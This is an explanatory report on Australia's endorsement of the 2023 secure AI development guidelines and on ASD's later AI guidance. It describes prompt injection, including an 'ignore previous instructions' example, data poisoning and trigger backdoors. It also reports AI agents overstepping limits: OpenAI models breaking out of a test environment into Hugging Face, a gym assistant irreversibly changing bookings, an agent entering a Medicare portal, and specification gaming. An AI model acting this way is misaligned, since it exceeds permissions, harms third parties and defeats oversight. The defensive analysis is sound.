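# Australia and the 2023 Guidelines for Secure AI System Development

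## What are the 2023 guidelines, and what do they ask of AI developers?

In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and 22 other government agencies published the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, 20 pages of cyber security advice for organisations that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems. One of the 22 was the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC). ASD is Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, and ASD's ACSC is the part of it that publishes cyber security advice. ASD's ACSC co-sealed the guidelines, which means it endorsed a document that another agency led by adding its own name and emblem.

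NCSC, which is part of ASD's British counterpart, GCHQ, developed the guidelines with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. The US National Security Agency and the FBI also took part. Two agencies each joined from Estonia, Japan and Poland, and one each from Canada, Chile, Czechia, France, Germany, Israel, Italy, New Zealand, Nigeria, Norway, Singapore and South Korea. With Australia and the UK, that makes 23 agencies from 18 countries. NCSC's press release, *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, lists only 22 because it omits Poland's digital ministry. China is not among the countries, as SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) noted, although it had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks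 earlier the same month.

That declaration came out of the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and dealt with "frontier" AI, the most advanced models. The guidelines, by contrast, apply to all types of AI system, as CISA stressed when it released them on 26 November, a day before the British and Australian editions. In *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, NCSC policy official Claire W linked the summit to the guidelines through one idea, "secure by design", under which makers build security in from the start and take responsibility for their customers' security.

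Seventeen outside organisations contributed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and research centres at Stanford and Georgetown. Several of them sell the models that other developers build on, so some contributors also face the guidelines' heaviest demands. The edition on ASD's website, Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), has the same recommendations and is still dated 27 November 2023, although NCSC and CISA promised regular reviews. ASD has also published translations, including a Tok Pisin version for readers in Papua New Guinea, NCSC's *Ol guideline bilong secure AI system development* (2024).

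### Why AI gets its own security advice

The agencies use "AI" to mean only machine learning, so the guidelines don't cover systems that follow hand-written rules. In machine learning, software components called models find patterns in data without a human having programmed the rules, and use statistical reasoning to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. The agencies give separate advice for these systems because models have kinds of weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. Attackers can use these weaknesses to degrade a model's performance, take unauthorised actions or extract sensitive information.

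Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in the text an AI model reads, so that the model acts on them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by NCSC technical director David C two years after the guidelines, gives the clearest official explanation. In his example, a recruiter uses a language model to score job applications. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve them for interview, and the model may well comply. SQL injection, an older attack on databases, also passes off data as commands. Programmers learnt to stop it because databases handle commands and data differently, so software can keep the two apart. A language model just predicts the next fragment from a single run of text, so there is no boundary to enforce. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt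 injection.

Data poisoning means corrupting the data or feedback from which a model learns. Earlier research assumed that an attacker controlled some percentage of the training data, which would make the biggest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets of 6 to 260 billion text fragments. The number of poisoned documents an attack needed stayed almost the same throughout, so an attacker has to corrupt a smaller share of a larger dataset.

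The agencies warned that attackers may be able to reconstruct a model's training data, and they also warned of two ways to steal the model itself. A thief can take its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, or ask it enough questions to build an imitation from its answers. The second method requires no break-in. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns in which three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models to improve their own models.

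### Who answers for security

The agencies address their advice mainly to "providers". A provider is a person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and releases it or puts it into service under its own name. This definition is wide enough to include a government department that hires a contractor to build a chatbot and then launches it under the department's name.

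According to NCSC and its partners, it is increasingly uncommon for the simplest arrangement to apply, in which one provider makes the whole system and one user types in the questions. Providers now assemble systems from other people's models, data and remote services, which makes them users of those components as well. The agencies reason that both these providers and end users seldom have the visibility or expertise to judge the risks in what they are using. The provider of a component should therefore take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain. It should build in protections where it can and make the most secure setting the default. Where it cannot remove a risk, it should tell the next user what risk they and their own users are accepting, and how to use the component securely.

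Later research supports the reasoning. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 50 defences for language models that customers reach as an online service, and found that only the company running the service can put 30 of them in place. Customers cannot make up for any of those 30 that the company leaves out. Developers only partly meet the duty to inform. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly assessment of what the big developers disclose, companies tend to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but with limited detail on method and limited involvement of third parties. Downstream providers often cannot check the results they receive.

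The agencies acknowledge that secure by design takes significant resources throughout a system's life, but they argue that it prevents more expensive redesigns later.

The guidelines group their 17 recommendations into four stages of an AI system's life. Suppose that an Australian Government agency builds a chatbot to answer public enquiries, using an outside company's language model through an API (an interface that lets one program call on another). The agency is a user of the model and the provider of the chatbot. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the UK government commissioned, includes a similar scenario, with a local council as one of its cases. A real Australian example is an AI search tool for the public website of the Department of Veterans' Affairs (DVA). DVA's *A smarter way to search* announced a test version starting on 30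 July 2025. The tool uses an OpenAI model, and iTnews' *Veterans' Affairs trials AI-enabled search* called it the first such public trial by a federal agency.

### Secure design

Before choosing a model, a provider should be confident that AI is the right tool for the task, and its leaders and developers should understand the threats. The provider should then carry out threat modelling, which means working out and writing down what would happen to the system, its users, the organisation and wider society if an attacker compromised an AI component or the component behaved unexpectedly.

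Developers next choose whether to train a model, adapt an existing one or use someone else's through an API. Anyone who works with an outside supplier should examine that supplier's security. Anyone who imports a model should treat its weights as untrusted third-party code, scan them and open them only in isolation, because the files that hold weights can also contain commands that run when a computer loads them. Zhou and colleagues cite a scan of Hugging Face, a public library of models, that found 91 malicious models. The agencies also want providers to consider a model's size and complexity as a security matter, because simpler and more transparent models can be easier to interpret and audit.

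The guidelines also recommend that providers restrict the actions that AI components can trigger, such as changing files or sending output to other systems, using non-AI fail-safes if necessary. Providers should also give users no more access than they need, and have them opt in to the riskier capabilities.

The restriction on actions matters most for the enquiry chatbot. David C repeats a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a language model processing information from some party should have its privileges reduced to that party's. Anyone can type into a public chatbot, so it should have access only to what an anonymous member of the public can already reach. A successful prompt injection might still produce a foolish or offensive answer, but it could not give access to a pensioner's file. The existing Australian tools follow this pattern. DVA's *About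 the AI-enabled search capability* describes a search that reads only public web pages and runs separately from the systems holding veterans' records. DTA (2026) announces a similar tool from the Digital Transformation Agency and states that it cannot see personal information or process requests. Neither agency presents its design as an application of the 2023 guidelines.

Even a chatbot that can only talk still poses a privacy risk, because people will type their own details into it and those details go to the outside company. The agencies suggest that providers make users log in and confirm before they send potentially sensitive information to an external service. A login doesn't suit an enquiry service open to everyone, so the nearest workable substitute may be a clear warning or a filter that catches identity numbers before they are sent.

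### Secure development

At the development stage, a provider should hold the suppliers of its models, data and code to the standards it applies to other software, and should have an alternative ready in case a critical system's supplier does not meet them. It should know where its assets are and be able to restore them to a known good state. These assets include models, data, prompts, user feedback, logs, and assessments of a model's potentially unsafe capabilities. Logs need particular care because they record whatever users typed.

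The provider should also document its models, datasets and system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). This should cover where the training data came from, what the system is for, its limits and guardrails, and how it is likely to fail. The provider should also keep track of technical debt, meaning shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. The agencies expect AI projects to have a lot of it, because development moves fast and the field lacks settled protocols.

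The agency with the chatbot cannot document the training data of a model it rents, so it has to rely on what the company chooses to disclose. It can, however, record each version of the system prompt, the web pages the chatbot draws its answers from, and the tests each version passed, so that staff can go back to an earlier version when something breaks. An ordinary keyword search and a telephone line would be enough of a backup if the supplier fails.

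### Secure deployment

Once the system is ready to go live, the agencies recommend access controls on APIs, models, data and training pipelines, and separate environments for sensitive code and data. They also recommend guarding against model theft with controls on the query interface that detect and block attempts to extract confidential information.

As soon as training ends, the developer should also compute and share cryptographic hashes of the model files and datasets. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes, so customers can check that the model they received is the one the developer made. The check won't detect training data that somebody poisoned before the developer computed the hashes, because the hashes will still match.

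The guidelines ask developers to release a model or system only after a security evaluation, such as red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its faults. Safety and fairness tests are outside the guidelines' scope. Because incidents will still happen, providers should have response plans, train staff to follow them, keep offline backups of critical resources, and give customers good audit logs at no extra charge. They should also tell users plainly what the system does badly, which parts of security users are responsible for, and who might see or store their data.

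Our imaginary agency has no model weights to hash, but it must protect its key to the company's API, because a thief could run up bills or pose as the agency. It can cap the number of questions per visitor. It can also ask testers to plant hidden instructions on a copy of its web pages and see whether the chatbot follows them. It needs to decide in advance who may switch the chatbot off outside working hours. DVA again offers a rough example of how to meet the duty to inform. Its page warns that answers may contain errors, tells veterans to verify anything important through official channels, and asks them to report anything suspicious.

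### Secure operation and maintenance

After launch, the provider should measure the system's outputs to detect sudden and gradual changes in behaviour. These changes can be signs of an intrusion or of "data drift", in which real-world conditions come to differ from the model's training data. The provider should also log inputs, as far as privacy law allows, so that it can investigate misuse and spot inputs crafted to deceive the model. David C adds that attackers usually need several tries, so detailed logs of their failed attempts can reveal them early.

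Updates should install automatically by default. Since a new dataset or a reworded prompt can change how a system behaves, the agencies want providers to treat major updates as new versions and to let customers try them first. They also want providers to share lessons in information-sharing groups, give security researchers permission to look for flaws and report them, and publish bulletins when the wider community needs to know.

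The advice on updates protects the chatbot from a failure that the agency might otherwise never understand. When the outside company improves its model, the chatbot may start answering a question about pension eligibility differently, even though the agency has changed nothing. With preview access to the new model and a fixed version to fall back on, the agency can rerun its tests before it switches. Logging is harder to settle because the guidelines contain no rule for balancing security against privacy. Full records of prompts help an investigator, but they also store citizens' worries and personal details. DVA keeps no search history in a form that identifies people, which protects privacy but leaves investigators with less evidence after an attack.

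### Is it only ordinary security advice?

Reviewers were lukewarm about the guidelines. SiliconANGLE called the document "a curious collection of common sense suggestions" that repeated long-held security precepts, such as managing technical debt, though it considered the document a useful read. Chris Hughes, a security adviser at the software firm Endor Labs and a fellow at CISA, said in Dark Reading's *CISA, NCSC Offer a Road Map, Not Rules* that the guidelines did not try to reinvent the wheel. He was more critical in TechFinitive's *NCSC AI development guidelines fall short, security experts say*, saying they would not help organisations much if their security was already decent.

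Perhaps half of the text follows existing practices for secure software. The agencies say they aligned the guidelines with these practices, and they tell providers to read the guidelines alongside established advice. A rough division of the recommendations shows that the other half is different.

| Stage | Ordinary security practice | Specific to machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Staff training, supplier checks, least privilege, secure defaults | Treating weights as untrusted code; limiting the actions a model can trigger; weighing a model's complexity as a security matter |
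| Development | Supplier standards, version control, technical debt | Records of training data, prompts and likely failures |
| Deployment | Access controls, incident plans, offline backups | Defences against copying through queries; hashes of weights and datasets; red teaming of models |
| Operation and maintenance | Automatic updates, vulnerability reporting | Watching for drift and deceptive inputs; treating major changes to data or prompts as new versions |

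A company with excellent ordinary security would have had little reason to take most of the measures in the right-hand column. It might install every patch within a day and still load a model from an unknown source onto its servers without checking it first. Hughes's second remark therefore seems too strong. Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security consultancy NCC Group, took the opposite view in the firm's *News Reaction* (2023). He thought the guidelines defined specific actions and gave useful examples of problems his firm was already finding in practice, such as data poisoning and leaks of training data. The measures in the left-hand column matter too, because someone who wants to steal a model's weights will try ordinary methods of attack first.

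The complaint that the guidelines are vague is harder to answer. Joseph Thacker, a security researcher at AppOmni, told TechFinitive that the guidance was "still pretty vague" about practical actions, and its treatment of prompt injection supports this. The term occurs once, in the introduction. The recommendations call for "appropriate" checks on inputs, "appropriate" restrictions on actions and "effective" guardrails, but leave developers to work out what those are. Somebody building the enquiry chatbot from the 2023 text alone could easily conclude that a filter for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" would be enough, but David C explained in 2025 that such a filter fails because an attacker can reword the instruction in endless ways. Some of this vagueness is probably due to the guidelines' scope, since the same recommendations have to apply to a bank's fraud detector and an image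 classifier as well as a chatbot.

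## What did co-sealing commit Australia to?

By co-sealing the guidelines, ASD's ACSC publicly endorsed the advice as sound. It took on no legal duty and created none for the Australian Government or Australian companies. Advice this general would be hard to enforce, and the agencies never set out to enforce it. Officials at the launch nevertheless spoke of a "commitment" and an "agreement", which suggests that governments had made promises to one another.

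### What a seal means

NCSC announced that agencies from 17 other countries would "endorse and co-seal" the guidelines, but did not explain what "co-seal" meant. Neither did CISA when it counted 23 co-sealing organisations, including itself and NCSC. The practice is common enough that CISA keeps a web page of "Joint-Seal AI Publications".

Other partners' descriptions are more helpful. New Zealand's NCSC files the guidelines under "Joint Guidance" and explains that the UK led the work and 23 agencies endorsed it. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore calls them a "product" led by the British NCSC, with the same 23 endorsements. The US National Security Agency called them a "Cybersecurity Information Sheet" in a press release (NSA, 2023). Japan's cyber security centre used stronger language, announcing that it had signed the guidelines, according to SOFTIC, a Japanese body concerned with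 software law. The British NCSC's press release also lists the partners as "signatories". But people sign open letters as well as treaties, so these words are weak evidence of a binding commitment. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026) described the Japanese centre's successor as "endorsing" later guidance on AI supply chains, which Australia and others also backed.

NCSC named the 21 agencies that joined it and CISA as publishing partners, and the disclaimer refers to "authoring organisations", so ASD's ACSC can fairly count as an author on paper. Neither the guidelines nor the launch releases record who wrote which passage. The one visible Australian contribution is an introduction to AI by ASD's ACSC in the list of further reading. NCSC and CISA were to carry out the regular reviews that Claire W promised, so Australia didn't commit to maintaining the guidelines.

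ASD's ACSC had put its name to joint guidance before. In April 2023 it joined American, British, Canadian, German, Dutch and New Zealand agencies in urging software makers to ship products that are secure by design, as HSToday's *U.S. and International Partners Publish Guidance* reported. Two months after the guidelines came out, ASD's ACSC led a publication that ASD's *New guidance for engaging with artificial intelligence* (2024) described as "co-sealed with the international intelligence community". In the *ASD Annual Report 2024–25*, ASD wrote that it had "contributed to or led" a wide range of joint products, and presented this work as part of its commitment to collective cyber resilience. That commitment is very general and isn't tied to any particular recommendation.

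### What the text requires

The guidelines contain no promise by any government. In them, "we" means the agencies and "you" means the provider. The agencies use "we" to define terms, suggest measures and urge people to read or follow advice. Most of the recommendations describe in the present tense what a well-run provider already does, such as "You treat logs as sensitive data". The agencies set no deadline, ask for no reports, arrange no compliance checks and attach no penalty for ignoring the advice. They also accept that some of the guidelines will not apply directly to every organisation, and leave each organisation to weigh them against its own uses and threats.

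The disclaimer makes it even harder to read the guidelines as a legal commitment. The agencies provide the information "as is" and accept no liability for losses from its use, except where the law requires otherwise. They also state that the document does not endorse any outside organisation, product or service. Following all 17 recommendations would therefore not entitle a company to call its chatbot ASD-approved.

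A provider that disregards the guidelines breaks no rule by doing so. A duty to follow them could come from a customer's contract or a statute that included them. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin read more into the guidelines, calling them "another brick in the wall of AI regulation" and writing that they "impose responsibilities" on parties throughout the supply chain. The firm is partly right, because the agencies do assign responsibility to the makers of AI components.

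### Did governments promise anything?

The case that co-sealing was a promise rests mainly on two statements that CISA published at the launch. Its director, Jen Easterly, called the release "a key milestone in our collective commitment", by governments across the world, to AI that is secure by design. Then US Secretary of Homeland Security Alejandro Mayorkas said the guidelines represented "an historic agreement that developers must invest in, protecting customers" at each step of design and development. According to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2023), a senior US official went further and described the document as the first detailed international agreement on keeping AI safe from rogue actors.

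Neither statement describes an exchange of promises. Easterly described the guidelines as one milestone in a commitment that governments already had. Mayorkas described an agreement about what developers must do. His words resemble the guidelines' passage on the resources that secure by design requires, which says "developers must invest" in features that protect customers. That "must" describes what the principle requires of a developer who adopts it, and places no obligation on Australia or any other government.

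Much of the confusion comes from the word "agreement", which can mean agreeing that something is true without agreeing to do anything about it. Easterly used the word in that sense when she told Reuters that the guidelines were "an agreement that the most important thing" at the design phase is security. Reuters called the agreement non-binding and its recommendations mostly general. Lindy Cameron, then head of the NCSC, probably gave the most accurate description when she spoke of a "common understanding" of the risks and of ways to reduce them.

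The shared opinion still had some political value. Easterly told Reuters that the guidelines were the first affirmation she had seen that AI should not just be about "cool features", speed to market and lower costs. An Australian official who wants a supplier to slow down and test its product can point out that agencies in 18 countries hold the same view, but the guidelines give the official no power to compel the supplier.

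### The Bletchley Declaration and treaties

Governments had made political promises about AI at Bletchley Park earlier that month. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK Government published, "we" means the countries themselves. They "resolve to work together" on AI risks, to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and to keep up a global dialogue, and they look forward to meeting again in 2024. Most of these commitments are soft, since the countries cooperate "as appropriate" and recognise that their approaches may differ with national circumstances and law. Even so, the countries are describing their own future conduct, which the agencies behind the guidelines never do.

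The Australian Government also treated signing the declaration as its own act. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles and Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, represented the country at the summit. In *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*, Husic's office said the declaration "signals our commitment to work with the international community" on guardrails for AI. Australia also took on specific tasks at the summit, while co-sealing the guidelines brought none that were comparable. According to the release, Australia would share expertise with the AI Safety Institute the UK was setting up, and Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist of the national research agency CSIRO, would sit on the panel overseeing an annual report on the science of AI safety.

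Endorsing the guidelines was separate from joining the Bletchley Declaration. New Zealand's cyber security agency endorsed the guidelines in November 2023, but the country did not join the declaration until 23 October 2024. Agencies from Czechia, Estonia, Norway and Poland also endorsed the guidelines, although those countries were not named among the countries at Bletchley. The European Union, to which all but Norway belong, was there.

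A treaty is a much more serious undertaking than either document. Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, or DFAT, defines it as a written agreement between states or international organisations, governed by international law, that creates legal rights and obligations. The steps in DFAT's *Australia’s treaty-making process* take many months:

1. The lead minister obtains a mandate to negotiate from the Foreign Minister or from Cabinet.
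2. Officials negotiate the text and consult other interested agencies, the states and territories.
3. Ministers and the Federal Executive Council, which gives formal approval to government acts, approve the treaty. Agencies should allow about eight weeks for this.
4. Australia's representative signs.
5. The government tables the treaty in both houses of Parliament for 15 or 20 joint sitting days while the Joint Standing Committee on Treaties examines it. This usually takes four to six months.
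6. Parliament passes any legislation that the treaty needs, and the treaty enters into force.

The guidelines create no rights or obligations between states, so they could not be a treaty whatever procedure the agencies had followed. DFAT also recognises "instruments of less-than-treaty status", often called memoranda of understanding. DFAT's *Australia’s practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments* explains that these express a political commitment without creating legal rights or obligations, and that they do not go through the treaty process. The legal scholar Andrew Byrnes, in *Time to put on the 3-D glasses*, describes most of them as binding "only as a matter of political or moral obligation" and asks whether the treaties committee should examine them too.

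The Bletchley Declaration seems to fit DFAT's description of the lesser class of instrument, but the guidelines probably don't meet even that description. DFAT wants the wording of such an instrument to make the participants' intention clear, and in the guidelines 23 agencies give advice to other people without committing to do anything for each other.

### Why ASD could not bind developers

ASD had no power to oblige Australian companies to follow the guidelines by co-sealing them. The Intelligence Services Act 2001 lists ASD's functions, which do not include making security rules for private developers. In the May 2024 compilation on the Federal Register of Legislation (2024), ASD's role in protecting information is to provide "material, advice and other assistance" on the security and integrity of electronic information. ASD has more forceful functions, such as disrupting cybercrime by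 electronic means, but the Act directs that one at people and organisations outside Australia.

Under the Act, ASD can advise federal and state authorities and any "foreign person or entity". It can also help any other person or body if the purpose is to protect or facilitate interstate or overseas trade, or if the help is delivered by post, telephone or a similar service. These conditions follow the federal Parliament's constitutional powers over trade and communications, and they seem wide enough to cover a public website of advice for software companies. An amending Act of November 2024 did not turn this role into a regulator's (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024). Its rules on how ASD may share certain information about cyber incidents still describe ASD's preventive work with organisations as "technical advice and assistance".

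ASD takes the same view of its own authority. It bases the Information Security Manual (ISM), its catalogue of recommended security measures, on its functions under the 2001 Act and calls the manual its "considered advice". *Using the Information security manual* (2026) says that the law does not require organisations to comply with the manual unless legislation, or a direction from a lawful authority, compels them. If ASD cannot make its own manual compulsory by publishing it, it cannot make a British-led document compulsory by adding its emblem. Even when ministers sign a treaty, Parliament must pass any change to domestic law that the treaty requires.

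### What Australia did take on

Co-sealing did limit what ASD can later say. It can no longer plausibly claim to have no view on whether makers of AI components should be responsible for their customers' security, or on whether developers should test a model's security before release. If it later told developers that secure default settings were optional, critics could cite the guidelines it had co-sealed. This accountability is weak because it depends on somebody noticing and caring, but it is stronger than what a private exchange of views between agencies would have produced.

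People can also reasonably expect ASD's later advice to agree with what it endorsed in 2023, or expect ASD to explain why the advice has changed. ASD encouraged that expectation in January 2024, when it and its partners published *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*. The ASD-led publication focused on using AI securely and referred developers to the 2023 guidelines. ASD could still revise a recommendation without going back on its endorsement, because the guidelines themselves call for providers to keep reassessing their choice of model as research advances and the threat changes.

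The advice also applies to government agencies, because the definition of a provider covers public bodies. The veterans' department, for example, became a provider with its AI search tool. An agency, like a private company, is legally free to disregard the guidelines, though it would be disregarding advice from the government's own cyber security experts, and a separate government policy may require it to take the same measures. The definition has no exception for intelligence agencies, so ASD is itself a provider whenever it puts an AI system into service under its own name.

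## What AI security guidance has ASD issued since?

ASD has written most of its later AI advice for people who use AI or have to defend against it, whereas the 2023 guidelines were for people who build it. It published little on the subject before 2026. The pace picked up that April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that ASD (2026) noted for its advanced software engineering and cyber security abilities. ASD put out a notice two days after the announcement, and its publications list and its news page filled quickly from then on. These are the main items:

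| Date | Publication | Lead agency and partners | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* | ASD, with agencies from ten other countries | Organisations that use AI |
| October 2025 | *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations* | ASD, with Japan and others | Organisations that rely on AI suppliers |
| 4 December 2025 | *Principles for the secure integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* | CISA, with ASD | Operators of industrial equipment |
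| 14 January 2026 | Guidance on AI for small business | ASD | Small businesses |
| 9 and 30 April 2026 | Notices on frontier AI models | ASD | Businesses and government |
| 1 May 2026 | *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | ASD, with CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA), and agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the UK | Government, critical infrastructure and large organisations |
| 27 May 2026 | *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* | ASD | Senior security leaders |
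| 6 July 2026 | *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* | ASD | Boards, executives and security teams |
| 24 July 2026 | Notice on agentic AI after a test by OpenAI | ASD | Businesses and government |
| 5 August 2026 | Guidance on frontier AI threats | ASD, with the Australian Institute of Company Directors | Company boards |
| 11 August 2026 | Notice on an AI assistant that altered a gym's bookings | ASD | Everyone, including families |
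| September 2026 | *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations* | ASD | Australian organisations |
| 12 November 2026 | *Securing AI testing environments* | ASD | Organisations that test AI models and agents |

The NSA led two other publications that ASD recommends, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024) and *AI Data Security* (May 2025). ASD lists the first among its own resources in its cyber defence guidance, which suggests ASD regards it as partly its own.

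### Questions for buyers

*Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* was ASD's first advice for users of AI rather than developers. CISA (2024) announced it on 23 January. ASD's partners on it included Sweden, which had not joined the 2023 guidelines. It refers developers to those guidelines and lists 12 questions for organisations that use AI or are thinking about it. Several are ordinary security questions, such as whether staff need more than a password to log in. Others are specific to AI, such as whether a supplier will retrain its model on what staff type in, and what will happen to that data when the contract ends.

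The agencies also discussed harm that can occur without an attacker, such as "hallucinations", the false statements that AI models sometimes produce. They gave the example of a New York lawyer who relied on ChatGPT and filed a brief citing at least six invented court cases.

One of the 12 questions is whether a system is secure by design, including its supply chain. The agencies suggest that buyers consider whether a product follows the 2023 guidelines and look for vendors who are open about how they developed and tested their products. This may lead some vendors to follow the guidelines to win customers, even if they would not do so for an agency with no power over them.

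But the question is hard for a buyer to answer, because there is no certificate to ask for and an outsider can't easily tell whether a vendor's checks on inputs are "appropriate". Answering it also means that users do some of the work the agencies had given to providers in 2023.

ASD has since published more guidance for buyers. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* ends with two sets of questions for vendors, including which countries process a customer's data and whether the customer can switch the AI off. ASD tells buyers to ask for figures from real operations instead of marketing claims. It also promotes "Secure by Demand", under which customers hold suppliers to account by buying only products that are secure by design, which is much firmer advice than "consider". A bank could put the questions into a tender, but a small firm that subscribes to a chatbot probably has nobody to ask.

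ASD also has joint guidance for company boards with the Australian Institute of Company Directors. AICD (2026) described it as a way for boards to ask management the right questions about frontier AI. According to iTnews' *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says*, one of its four main points is that boards should treat foreign ownership, control and influence of an AI provider as a cyber risk in its own right. This goes further than the 2023 advice to examine a supplier's security, because a well-secured supplier can still be subject to a foreign government.

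### What the supply chain guidance added

In October 2025 ASD expanded the 2023 advice on suppliers into a separate publication. Insurance Business' *ASD flags AI supply chain risks for Australian businesses* lists the technical risks ASD identified: low-quality or biased training data, data poisoning, leaks of training data, models that are poisoned or carry malware, and flaws in outside software and infrastructure.

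The 2023 guidelines covered most of these in some form. The clearest addition is biased and low-quality data, since the agencies had left fairness testing out of scope in 2023. ASD included such data because it can make a model less accurate. A company that buys a model inherits this fault even if nobody in the supply chain meant harm.

ASD's recommended measures include collecting data in a standard way, validating models before deployment, monitoring them continuously, and keeping a full software bill of materials, which is an inventory of a product's components. When someone finds a flaw in a common software library, an organisation can use the inventory to check whether it is affected. The inventory is less useful against a poisoned model, because it records which model the organisation has but not what the model learnt. Validation and monitoring have to catch poisoning, but they can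 miss it if an attacker has trained the model to misbehave only when its input contains a rare phrase, since the model will pass every test that leaves the phrase out.

By May 2026, ASD also wanted organisations to track the models, data sources, outside services and hosting behind their AI systems, using an "AI bill of materials" or an equivalent.

### The guidance on agentic AI

ASD wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with agencies from the other members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Agentic AI systems plan and take actions through software tools with little human intervention. The guidance keeps the 2023 sequence of design, development, deployment and operation, but now names the readers of each stage. The design advice is mainly for developers, and the development advice is for developers and vendors. The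 advice on deployment and operation is mostly for vendors and for operators, the organisations that run the agents.

The agencies sort the risks into five groups. Privilege risks come first, because an agent's permissions limit the damage it can do. An agent with too much access might delete critical records, and anyone who steals its digital keys can act in its name. Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets up the system. For example, the system might check an agent's permissions only at start-up, which lets an attacker later exploit an approval that should have lapsed.

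Behaviour risks concern what the agent does. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates because they require restarts. The agencies call this specification gaming, meaning that the agent achieves its stated goal but defeats the purpose. Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and outside data, which can lead one agent to accept another's false output as fact. Accountability risks arise because a result may come from a long chain of decisions by several agents, recorded in enormous logs, which makes it hard for investigators to work out what went wrong and who is responsible.

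In the scenario for privilege risks, an organisation has an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To save trouble, it gives the agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at the start. Other agents gradually come to rely on whatever the purchasing agent produces. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the purchasing agent uses and inherits the agent's access, which is enough to alter contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because they show a trusted agent acting within its permissions. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone without authority gets a trusted party to act for them.

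Much of this could also happen through a careless clerk's account, without any AI. The agencies would probably agree, since they describe AI systems as fundamentally IT systems and want organisations to manage them within existing security frameworks. They recommend mostly familiar remedies: the narrowest possible permissions, credentials that expire when a job is done, and a fresh check before every privileged action. They also say that people should approve high-impact actions, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are.

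This guidance is more specific than the 2023 guidelines, which some critics found vague. It lists more than 100 recommended practices across the four stages, compared with 17 broader recommendations in 2023. It discusses prompt injection throughout, whereas the 2023 guidelines mentioned it once. The agencies recommend filters against prompt injection but state that controls on inputs only partially mitigate the common risks. They also write that current methods of evaluating agents can be so sensitive to small changes that reliable validation is "nearly impossible".

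### From attackers to the AI's own conduct

In 2023 the agencies wrote mainly about attackers, although they also asked providers to plan for an AI component behaving unexpectedly. By May 2026 the guidance had a separate risk group for unexpected behaviour, covering AI systems that hide their abilities or intentions and systems that act differently when evaluated.

In July 2026 ASD (2026) published a notice about a test in which OpenAI's models went beyond their testing environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a public library of models, while looking for the solutions to the test. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, and ASD stressed that the test did not reflect normal conditions. But nobody had attacked the models or told them to break into Hugging Face.

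ABC News reported on 10 August that an AI assistant had made changes in an Australian gym's booking system so that it could reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant was doing what its user had asked, but the user had not explicitly approved its method. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo what it had done. A day later, ASD (2026) cited the incident as an example of the behaviour risks it had described in May.

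ASD advised individuals to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That advice doesn't fit this case very well, because booking a gym class is already a very low-risk task. The harm came from what the assistant was able to change, and it fell on a stranger. ASD also suggested that a person should approve an agent's actions where they may affect other people or outside services, which would have been more likely to save the customer's place. It warned organisations with online services that agents might quickly find and exploit flaws in those services. Such organisations may neither build nor use AI, so ASD's readership had widened again.

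In September ASD issued an alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something its makers or users did not intend. ASD's summary offers advice on reducing the risks and using AI securely, but does not mention a specific incident.

The same month, Australians learnt that an AI agent had accessed a government service. White reported in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* that an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service on 18 June while researching health statistics. The department learnt of it only on 10 September, by email, according to White, who called it the first publicly disclosed case of agentic AI accessing a government website without human instruction. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* that,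 according to OpenAI, the agent had reached aggregate statistics and file names, with no sign that it had reached customers' personal details.

ASD has also published guidance on the "harness" of an AI agent, the software that surrounds a model and connects it to tools, in *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*. In November it issued *Securing AI testing environments* to help organisations test AI models and agents safely.

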